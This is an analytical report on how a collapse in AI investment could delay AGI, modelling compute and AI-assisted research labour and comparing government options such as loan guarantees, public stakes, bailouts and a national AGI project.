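How much of Anthropic's acceleration would survive a loss of funding depends on how much of it came from compute. METR was confident that training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but training compute excludes the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Tadepalli takes software progress to be proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so a tenfold rise in labour makes research 3.5 times as fast on its own,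 and ten times as fast if R&D compute also rises tenfold. Allowing for growth in R&D compute brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50%.

Anthropic's accounts give this explanation some support, since its compute spending grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, though partly because of higher prices. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead assumes that only labour growth had accelerated, and concludes that the doubling of progress rules out the view that a fixed rate of compute growth holds research back almost completely. That conclusion is less secure if Anthropic's experimental compute also grew faster than before.

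### How much labour would replace the missing compute

The version of the model that includes researchers makes it possible to estimate how much AI would have to help. If g is the growth rate of compute and h is the growth rate of research labour, time horizon grows at

γ × [g + 0.95 × (0.33 × g + 0.67 × h)]

The table shows how fast labour would have to grow to keep the time horizon growing at its old rate, starting from fourfold growth in compute and 1.6-fold growth in labour. The weights of compute and labour in algorithmic progress, 0.33 and 0.67, come from an estimate for OpenAI. The last column uses Tadepalli's weights instead.

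| Yearly growth in compute | Labour growth needed, OpenAI weights | Labour growth needed, Tadepalli's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| 2× | 6.7× | 11× |
| None | 28× | 71× |

In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that AI made them four times as productive. By November, the informal figure was 12 times. A threefold rise in seven months is about 6.6-fold a year, and with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, research labour would be growing about tenfold a year. If these figures are taken at face value, AI could roughly make up for slower compute growth, at twofold a year instead of fourfold, but it would fall far short of making up for compute not growing at all.

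Labour would have to keep growing 6.7-fold a year, and after three years each member of staff would need to get 73 times as much done as at the start. Automated researchers also run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that lost funding would have to choose between using its chips to run automated researchers and using them to run those researchers' experiments.

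### When software could improve without more compute

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up by itself while compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Better AI does more research, which improves methods, which makes AI better again. They multiply the strength of each link in this loop:

return to research × r × 6.5 > 1

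The return to research is how fast methods improve relative to how fast research effort grows. It is set at 1 because both had been roughly tripling each year. Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for performance on many benchmarks. The coefficient of 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). The unknown is r, the proportional increase in research effort from one more point.

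The condition holds if r is more than about 15%. At that value, software keeps improving at a constant rate with no new chips. Below it, software still improves, but more and more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r has recently been about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). This estimate of r is on the high side, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and labour is only part of research effort. If labour accounts for 55% of that effort, r falls to about 5%.

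However, the loop is getting stronger. Claude models gained those 16 points in at most 19 months, so at that pace they would have gained about six points in the seven months when reported productivity tripled. Each point then corresponded to about 20% more labour, or 10% more research effort. That 10% is twice the earlier figure on the same basis, but still under 15%.

The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to tenfold a year. If methods improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. On that assumption, a value of 10% would be enough, and Anthropic's software could already keep accelerating without more compute. The effect of a funding collapse therefore depends partly on how fast methods are improving, and developers publish very little about that.

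Several obstacles could weaken the loop even if it passes the threshold:

- Some methods may work only at larger scale. In an extreme version, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. If both are 100, doubling A then achieves nothing until T rises too.
- AI may help with only some parts of the work. If it makes half of a process almost free, the other half still takes as long as before, so costs fall by no more than half.
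- AI may first improve at tasks that computers can check, such as coding and mathematics. Much of what AGI would have to do is hard to check.

Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early limit, but METR was studying a company whose compute was growing very fast. Davidson thinks a shortage of compute could still hold research back later, and that the question "could go either way".

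### If automated research arrives first

The timing of a funding collapse may matter as much as its size. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that in 2027 a company will probably be better off with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would meet most definitions of AGI.

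If AI systems will be able to do AI research by 2028, as some forecasts predict, a funding collapse that began now would probably come too late to prevent it. Developers have reserves, and data centres already under construction will keep adding compute in 2027. A collapse in 2028 would have even less effect, because the automated researchers would already exist and would be cheap to run on chips bought earlier. Progress could still slow if the feedback loop of AI improving AI were too weak to sustain itself.

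The forecast depends heavily on METR's assessment of one company. Lifland and colleagues read it as showing that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4%. Their simpler methods also give dates about a year apart, with mid-2027 coming from recent progress in research judgement and mid-2028 from staff's reports of their own productivity. Davidson also thinks full automation is closer than he had thought, but he is less confident than they are that progress would then keep accelerating.

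A funding collapse and late automation would also tend to occur together. AI that could replace a company's best researchers would be valuable to many customers, so investors would probably keep paying for it. Funding is more likely to collapse if AI improves slowly, which is also when further progress most needs new compute. So if the chance of AGI before 2028 is 50%, the chance that a collapse would be harmless is lower than 50%.

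### A crash as a cause and as evidence

A crash could be a reason to expect AGI later in two ways. It could delay AGI by reducing funding for compute and staff. It could also be evidence that AGI was already further off than people had thought, and would have arrived later than they expected even with full funding.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2031 if funding continues. She thinks a funding crash has a 20% chance of happening if AGI is that close and a 40% chance if it isn't. If a crash comes, her estimate should fall to 33%, which is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4). That drop occurs only because the crash is evidence that AGI is further away. If she also thinks the loss of money would delay AGI past 2031 in a quarter of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived by then, her estimate falls to 25%.

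How much the crash reveals about AI capability depends on its cause. It would be strong evidence if businesses stopped paying because AI agents couldn't do their work. It would be very weak evidence if interest rates rose or a conflict over Taiwan cut off the supply of chips, although the loss of compute could be just as large. OpenAI's flat revenue in late 2026 is weak evidence about AGI, since Anthropic was selling more over the same months.

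Share prices are also indirect evidence of what AI can do. Someone who already knows that time horizons are doubling every 129 days should change their forecast less after a crash than someone who had been relying on the market. A boom is likewise a reason to expect AGI sooner, partly because it funds development and partly because it is evidence that customers find AI useful.

### How long the delay could be

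The next table gives estimates of the delay caused by lost funding alone. The estimates start from time horizons of 16 hours at 50% reliability and 3.5 hours at 80%, that double every 129 days, and count a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000. They assume that the loss of funding permanently halves the growth rate of the time horizon, either immediately or after companies have installed the compute they already ordered.

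| Milestone | Time needed with full funding | Delay if growth halves now | Delay if it halves in one year | Delay if it halves in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 14 months | 14 months | 2 months | None |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | None |
| One-year tasks, 50% reliability | 30 months | 30 months | 18 months | 6 months |
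| One-year tasks, 80% reliability | 39 months | 39 months | 27 months | 15 months |

A lag of one to two years is a reasonable guess, given how long data centres take to build. The delays would be shorter if AI took over more of the research and longer if extra compute helps less at larger scales. None of the milestones is the same as AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

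A temporary slump would delay AGI less than a permanent slowdown. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold for two years and then returned to its old growth rate, it would be four times below trend, which is one year of normal growth. AGI would come about a year late, however far away it had been, whereas permanent twofold growth would double the remaining time.

This difference explains much of the gap between published forecasts and some informal ones. One estimate from an online forum, made when OpenAI expected only about $20 billion of annual revenue, was that models in 2031 could use 200 to 400 times as much compute as models did at the time, and that a bust might reduce this to as little as a third. Compute that grows fourfold a year makes up a factor of three in about ten months, and compute that grows twofold does so in 19. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a threefold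 reduction in compute would make the time horizon in 2031 about 2.6 times shorter. This effect is much smaller than their delays of four and seven years because the forum estimate assumes that a bust lowers the level of compute without permanently slowing its growth.

The forum estimate also assumes that at least one developer can afford two to four gigawatts for training by 2030, and the same amount to serve customers. Its author thought that $40–80 billion of yearly revenue would cover this. Anthropic's annualized revenue reached about $80 billion in October 2026, so it could already pay for that much compute if it kept its customers and could get out of its larger commitments.

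## How governments could support private developers

A government can keep AGI development going without running its own project. It can buy private companies' services, cut their taxes, provide them with land and power, guarantee their loans, take shares in them or rescue them after a crash. These measures differ in who gets the money and in whether any of it could pay for research.

| Support | Who gets the money | Public cost if AI succeeds | Public cost if AI fails | Effect on a developer |
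|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI services | Developers | The price of the services | The same | Replaces lost revenue |
| Tax relief | Mostly profitable companies | Lost tax | Less, because profits fall | Reduces costs |
| Loans for power | Power companies | Little or nothing | Unpaid loans | Speeds up construction |
| Loan guarantees | Lenders, after a default | Nothing, or a profit from fees | The lenders' losses | Makes borrowing cheaper and easier |
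| Buying new shares | Developers | Nothing, and the public shares the gains | Up to the full price | Provides cash to cover losses |
| Accepting donated shares | Nobody | Nothing, and the public shares the gains | Nothing | No direct help |
| Rescue after a crash | Whoever the government chooses, often lenders | Little, if the companies recover and repay | Most of the money | Depends on the terms |

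### Purchases and tax relief

Only purchases directly replace the revenue a developer loses in a slump. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 instead of rising to the planned $105 billion, the government would have to buy $55 billion of services to make up the difference. Much of that would be a subsidy unless its agencies needed that much AI. The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) mentions commentator Gary Marcus's suggestion that a rise in federal AI contracts in late 2025 might be a slow-motion bailout. But agencies would also buy more AI if it had improved, so the rise is weak evidence of a bailout.

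Tax relief helps profitable companies most. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla received $51 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. That is about as much as OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A developer that loses money usually owes little income tax, so a tax cut can't help it much unless the government pays the relief in cash.

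### Land and power

The US government has gone furthest in helping data centres get electricity. A 2025 executive order aims to speed up federal approval of construction (The White House, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*). In July 2026 the Energy Department finalized a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, 2026). The department has about $250 billion to lend (Industrial Info Resources, *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects Favored by Trump*).

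The Trump administration has also announced $17.5 billion of loans towards ten nuclear reactors. McDermott and Daly (2026), in *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, explain that the money will pay for parts with long lead times, not construction. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, expected dozens of reactors to follow. But the first ten won't open until the mid-2030s, which is too late to help a developer that runs short of money this decade.

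The largest project is in southern Ohio, next to the campus where Nvidia is guaranteeing part of OpenAI's lease. In February 2026 President Trump announced a $33 billion, 9.2-gigawatt gas power plant there (Marcellus Drilling News, *OpenAI in Talks to Lease OH Data Center*, 2026). The Energy Department is a partner in the wider development, which is on a former nuclear enrichment site (Shillcock, *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, 2026). In October an assistant energy secretary, Tim Walsh, came to Cincinnati to promote it. But SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is due to operate the power plant, so federal backing doesn't give the government control of the electricity. *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) found that analysts saw more pitfalls than promise in the plant.

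Cheaper electricity alone would save developers little, since electricity makes up only about 7% of a typical site's yearly cost. Getting power sooner is worth much more. If a finished one-gigawatt site waits a year for a connection, its owner bears about $7.6 billion in depreciation and capital costs with no revenue to cover them.

### A loan guarantee in numbers

Suppose Lantern, the invented developer, wants to borrow $100 million for servers and repay it in five equal yearly payments. Lenders think Lantern might fail, so they ask for 12% interest. If the government promises to cover their losses, they accept 5%.

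| $ million | No guarantee | Government guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Lantern's yearly payment | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Debt left if Lantern fails after two payments | 66.6 | 62.9 |
| Proceeds from selling the servers | 25 | 25 |
| Lenders' loss | 41.6 | 0 |
| Government's loss | 0 | 37.9 |

The guarantee saves Lantern $4.6 million a year, only about 15% of the $30 million it lost in its second year. A guarantee therefore does little to make up for a lack of customers.

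If Lantern repays the loan, the guarantee costs the public nothing. If Lantern has a 20% chance of failing after two payments, the expected cost is $7.6 million (0.2 × 37.9). The government could recover this by charging Lantern a fee of about $1.7 million a year, which would still leave Lantern almost $3 million a year better off. A lower fee would be a subsidy, though this might not be obvious until a borrower defaulted.

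Like the suppliers' backstops, a government guarantee is riskier in an industry-wide slump. If used servers flooded the market and Lantern's sold for only $10 million, the government would lose $52.9 million. A fee that was fair for one borrower could therefore be too low for a whole industry.

A guarantee can also increase how much developers build. If a developer has $40 billion of its own and lenders will pay for 60% of construction, it can build $100 billion worth of data centres. If a guarantee persuades lenders to pay for 80%, the same $40 billion supports $200 billion of construction. The guarantee may therefore do more to expand compute than to reduce a developer's losses.

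### OpenAI's request for a backstop

At a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described "an ecosystem of banks, private equity, maybe even governmental" support, according to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*. She said a federal guarantee would "really drop the cost of the financing" and allow more debt for each dollar of equity. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she wanted a guarantee because nobody knew how long AI data centres would last.

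She backed down within hours. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* quotes her post that OpenAI "is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments". On November 6 Sam Altman wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters". Tom's Hardware noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had ruled out a federal bailout hours earlier.

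Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that OpenAI was still "laying the groundwork for government guarantees", and cited a letter the company had sent to the White House nine days before Friar spoke. Nvidia's later guarantee in Ohio shows that the problem Friar described was real, but it does not show that taxpayers had to solve it.

The government has since considered lending to a company that supplies AI developers. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, the cloud company that rents buildings for Anthropic. The loan would strengthen the US supply chain for data centres and their parts, according to 凤凰网's account of the story, *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026). The talks show official interest but don't establish a government policy.

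The Pentagon office involved will be able to provide more than $200 billion of financing over the next few years. It can sometimes ask for shares in return, or for warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. Together with the Energy Department's $250 billion, that makes about $450 billion of lending capacity, about a ninth of the $4.1 trillion JPMorgan expects AI infrastructure to need by 2030. Both lenders also serve other industries.

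### Public shares in AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would own shares in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns to citizens. By then Altman had spent months privately pitching a government stake to officials, according to Fortune (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on June 2 with a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post, also warned against nationalization. Trump was more sympathetic to public ownership. He said that week that the government might take stakes in leading developers, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes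 In OpenAI* (2026)). He said this would "make 'em rich", referring to the American people (Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026)).

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as "very preliminary". OpenAI wanted other developers to do the same, but Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Sanders's plan is a bill, OpenAI's is a reported proposal, and Trump has publicly expressed interest without a detailed plan.

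At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion. Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year, which implies a yearly payout of about 5% of the fund's value. At the same rate, OpenAI's gift would pay each American about $9 a year.

OpenAI would get no money for research from this because it would donate the shares, as the Free Press Journal explains. If the government instead bought $62.5 billion of new shares, the money would cover OpenAI's planned cash burn for about 19 months. The government owns shares in other technology companies, including a 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel, according to Tom's Hardware.

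A donated stake could still help OpenAI indirectly. Axios noted that the government would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. The stake would also lose value if OpenAI failed, which might make officials more willing to rescue the company. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that public stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington.

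### The case for a rescue

Few people openly defend a rescue in advance. Sacks came close later in November 2025, when he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of US economic growth. "A reversal would risk recession," he added. "We can’t afford to go backwards." He then said he was puzzled that anyone could read this as support for a bailout.

The economic danger is real, even though Sacks's figure is disputed. Scherer cites later data suggesting that AI added little or nothing to US output in 2025. Such estimates differ partly because imported chips count as investment but don't add to domestic output. A crash could also spread through lenders. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, lists banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds among those financing data centres, although he opposes a bailout.

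Scherer replies that AI companies, unlike banks, don't hold the money people use to pay their bills, so an ordinary bankruptcy court can reorganize them while they keep operating. They also employ far fewer people than the carmakers the government rescued in 2009. Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors alone had in 2008. This is a good answer for developers and chip makers, but it is less helpful in deciding what should happen to a large lender. For financial institutions, he favours "speed bankruptcy", in which ownership of an insolvent firm passes immediately from shareholders to creditors.

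Governments could also justify a rescue on national security grounds. Fluidstack's chief executive, Gary Wu, has called compute a strategic national asset, and Congress guaranteed $250 million of loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 largely because of its importance to defence. Scherer thinks generative AI doesn't deserve such treatment because it makes too many errors and tends to fail at even moderately complex tasks. That objection is weaker now that the best models can complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. He argues more convincingly that the military can fund research on the particular AI systems it needs without saving every developer. And if OpenAI failed while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept going, the country would still have frontier AI.

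A rescue might also keep skilled teams together. Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis point out in The American Prospect that bankruptcy wipes out shareholders but leaves the data centres and intellectual property intact. Researchers are harder to keep. Anthropic pays its staff mostly in stock, and employees paid that way would have little reason to stay at a bankrupt company. Rivals would probably hire many of them if one developer failed, but a team could break up permanently if the whole industry were cutting research at once.

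### The case against a rescue

A government promise to cover losses can make a bad investment attractive. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and has an even chance of returning $160 million or $20 million. It returns $90 million on average, so it isn't worth building. But if its owners put in $20 million and borrow the other $80 million under a government guarantee, then, ignoring interest, they have an even chance of gaining $60 million or losing $20 million, which is an average gain of $20 million. If the data centre returns only $20 million, the government has to repay the remaining $60 million of the loan.

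| $ million | Success | Failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners receive | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Lenders receive | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Public pays | 0 | 60 | 30 |

The owners double their money on average and the lenders can't lose money, while the public pays an average of $30 million for a project that destroys value. Companies can learn to expect this kind of help. Scherer notes that US airlines spent 96% of their free cash flow on dividends and share buybacks in the decade before the pandemic, and then received another bailout.

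Critics also object that the public bears the risks while executives can profit from a rescue. West (2026) told senators in June that the American people would "absorb all of the downside risks" of the AI race. In 2009, General Motors' chief executive left with $20 million after the company had accepted more than $17 billion in public money.

Another risk is that governments rescue companies as a political favour. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis expect the Trump administration to protect AI companies because their leaders spent heavily to elect Trump in 2024. They also warn Democrats that a rescue wouldn't win AI companies' loyalty. The crypto industry benefited when the Biden administration protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, but it spent heavily to help Trump the following year. Much of their article is electoral advice, so they write more about why politicians might refuse a rescue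 than about whether one would help the economy.

Opposition comes from both parties' supporters. Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, complains that Republicans are leading Washington towards another "too big to fail". The Revolving Door Project, the progressive group where Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis work, asks Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstance in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). After the sector lost $500 billion of market value in six days of turmoil at Nvidia, Schiff wrote that "there will be no taxpayer-funded bailout".

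A government's promise to refuse bailouts may not hold in a crisis. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, then almost immediately rescued the insurer AIG. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher, told Hendrix (2026) that lawmakers should prepare for an AI crash now to avoid improvising. An agreed plan for bankruptcies would make a refusal more believable, because officials would have an alternative to a bailout when lenders asked for help.

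### Saving lenders without saving research

A government rescue can achieve its aims and still leave AGI research unfunded. In past crises, most of them described in Scherer's report, the outcome depended heavily on whom the government chose to protect.

| Crisis | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Central railroad, 1970 | Congress refused a rescue | The company went bankrupt, and publicly funded Amtrak followed in 1971 |
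| Airlines, 2001 | $15 billion package | Delta, Northwest, United and US Airways still went bankrupt within four years |
| General Motors and Chrysler, 2009 | $80 billion in total, including loans during bankruptcy | Both kept making cars while they restructured their debts |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Guarantee of all deposits, at an estimated cost of $20 billion | Depositors got their money and another bank took over the business |

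The carmaker bailouts are the closest model for saving a developer's research, because public money kept the companies operating, while the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank is closest to a plan that saves lenders. If OpenAI defaulted and the government repaid its landlords' debts, the lenders would be safe and the landlords could find new tenants, but OpenAI would still have no money to train its next model. A new tenant might use the chips to serve customers, or to run older models that needed no further research.

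Protecting lenders could make later research more expensive. The owner of a typical $38 billion site needs about $8.5 billion a year to cover its costs. If the lenders took their losses and a new owner bought the site for $10 billion, the new owner would need only about $3 billion a year and could charge researchers much less. If the government instead paid the original debts in full, the original owner would have less reason to sell cheaply.

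Lenders who had just lost most of their money might refuse to finance more data centres, and a government rescue could keep them in the market. That would help research only if some developer still wanted to borrow and had a believable way to repay. Few developers would meet both conditions in a slump caused by weak AI revenue.

The government could also help without spending anything, by letting a rich company buy a failing one. Under the "failing firm" defence in US competition law, regulators may allow a merger they would normally block if one of the companies seems insolvent. Scherer counts this as a covert bailout. A merger might preserve more research than a guarantee would, because a buyer such as Alphabet could keep paying for compute. But the buyer would choose which research to continue, and mergers within an industry typically lead to large layoffs, which Scherer puts at about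 30% of employees.

A rescue meant to keep AGI research going would therefore need different terms from one meant to calm lenders. Keeping OpenAI's R&D compute at its 2026 level would cost roughly $25 billion a year, plus the cost of researchers. The government would have to pay for this itself or require the developer to keep spending on research as a condition of receiving help.

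## Whether a government would pay for AGI development itself

A government that wanted AGI research to continue after investors stopped funding it could pay for the compute and the researchers directly. It wouldn't have to buy the data centres that serve customers, so the cost would be closer to one developer's research budget than to the whole industry's capital spending.

### What a public project would cost

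Anthropic is the best guide to what a public project would cost, because it has published its accounts. If about 73% of its compute spending still goes to research, as in the first half of 2026, its R&D compute costs about $29 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Its entire staff costs roughly another $7 billion, but a public project would need fewer salespeople, so about $35 billion a year seems a fair estimate. OpenAI's R&D compute costs roughly $25 billion, which suggests a similar total.

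The table uses a US GDP of $30.5 trillion, the figure implied by *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), and rounds the defence budget to $1 trillion.

| Yearly spending | $ billion | Share of US GDP | Share of the defence budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's research, late 2026 | 35 | 0.11% | 3.5% |
| The same budget after tripling once | 105 | 0.34% | 10.5% |
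| The same budget after tripling twice | 315 | 1.0% | 31.5% |
| The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, applied today | 122 | 0.4% | 12% |
| Capex of the nine large cloud companies, 2026 | 957 | 3.1% | 96% |

The United States could easily afford the budget in the first row. Keeping up the recent pace of growth would be much harder. If the budget tripled every year, as OpenAI's compute spending has, it would pass the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP in about 14 months.

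Official figures for the historical programmes come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

| Programme | Total cost, billions of 2008 dollars | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | 22 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–73 | 98 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
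| Energy technology research, 1974–2008 | 118 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Federal spending is now about $7 trillion a year, so $35 billion would be 0.5% of it, the same share as energy research at its peak. Berg and Ho also use a higher benchmark of 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion, which covers all of NASA, not just Apollo. It may also be too high, because the Congressional Research Service put NASA's peak budget at 1.5 times Apollo's, or about 0.6% of GDP.

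Private companies already spend a larger share of US GDP on AI infrastructure than the government spent on the Manhattan Project. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimated that AI infrastructure made up about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. A government spending at the Manhattan Project's peak rate could pay for several research programmes like Anthropic's, but it could not replace private spending on AI infrastructure.

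The cost would depend heavily on whether the government rented its chips. At typical costs of ownership, $29 billion a year would cover about 3.4 gigawatts. Building that capacity would cost about $130 billion up front. If, after a crash, buyers of bankrupt data centers rented them out for $3 billion a year per gigawatt, the same capacity would cost about $10 billion a year and the whole project about $17 billion a year.

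Early estimates for such projects can be badly wrong, though. The Manhattan Project's planners expected to spend about $148 million from 1942 to 1944. The project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times as much.

Current public budgets for AI research are small by comparison. US civilian agencies requested about $1.9 billion for it in the 2024 financial year, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report*. Governments have also built supercomputers for general scientific use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the cost of Japan's Fugaku at £585 million, which would pay for about eight days of a programme costing $35 billion a year. It also cites reports that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Each year's share would be roughly half to two-thirds of Anthropic's present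 annual research budget.

### Three ways to organise it

Proposals for public AGI development fall into three groups. A national project would put the work under direct government control. In a public-private partnership, companies would do the work under government contracts. An allied partnership would add other countries' money and resources.

| | Chips | Staff | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
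| National project | Government buys or rents them, or uses emergency powers to claim them | Government takes over developers' teams or recruits its own | Government buys or nationalises developers, or compels them to cooperate |
| Public-private partnership | Companies supply them under contract, perhaps with priority over other buyers | Researchers stay with their employers | Companies keep them and give the government access |
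| US-led allied partnership | Members pool money and draw on a supply chain that runs through several of them | Companies and allied countries contribute researchers | Companies contribute them in return for access and a share of the profits |

The legal basis for a national project would probably be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defence needs ahead of ordinary customers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government could use the act to make companies accept contracts and to control who gets scarce supplies. If the project took most of the chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would still be private. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

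Taking over the companies would settle who owns the models, but would be very expensive. Belfield thought in 2024 that buying the leading AI companies would cost trillions of dollars. Anthropic's valuation at its public offering and OpenAI's in its latest funding round add up to about $2.75 trillion, or nearly 80 years of the $35 billion research budget. A crash would lower that price. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) and the follow-up *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* argue for seizing the companies without compensating their owners. The courts would probably block this because the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property.

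A government may find it harder to get researchers than chips. It can't offer shares that might multiply in value, and staff can resign if their employer is nationalised. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list other inducements for developers to join a national project, including better security, extra compute, useful data and appeals to patriotism. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes racing to build AGI, and they describe these options without endorsing the project.

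Belfield prefers an allied partnership, partly because no country controls the whole supply chain. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, while Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap power. One model is the F-35 fighter jet program, whose partner countries get contracts and early deliveries according to how much they contribute. Belfield suggests starting with a small pilot and adding money only if it works.

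He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The national project comes first only on security, and the private one only on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he describes the question as unresolved.

Belfield's case for including companies is weaker if private funding has failed. He argues that governments would rather add to private money than replace it, because investors see a clear return from frontier AI. In a slump caused by weak returns, those investors would be gone, and the government would have to pay nearly all the costs of a partnership. A partnership might still be easier to set up than a national project, since the companies would be desperate for contracts.

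### The 2024 proposal and what followed

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI, and it wanted the Pentagon to give the work priority. The program was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk.

The commission had in mind something more like a partnership than the secret government laboratory suggested by the comparison with the Manhattan Project. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding. Asked how it would work, commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that "it has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive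 branch. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, for Reuters, notes that the commission also gave no specific investment strategy.

Two years later, the United States has no publicly announced programme to build AGI with federal money. The Energy Department has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, and in November 2025 President Trump launched the department's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. But the government has mostly left frontier development to companies. When the White House announced its voluntary accord with AI developers in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national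 intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The commission's focus has also shifted. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on how China uses data and on its attempt to control every layer of AI technology. In August, after a commission report on Chinese data policy, Kuiken called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to a Reuters report relayed by 观察者网 (2026).

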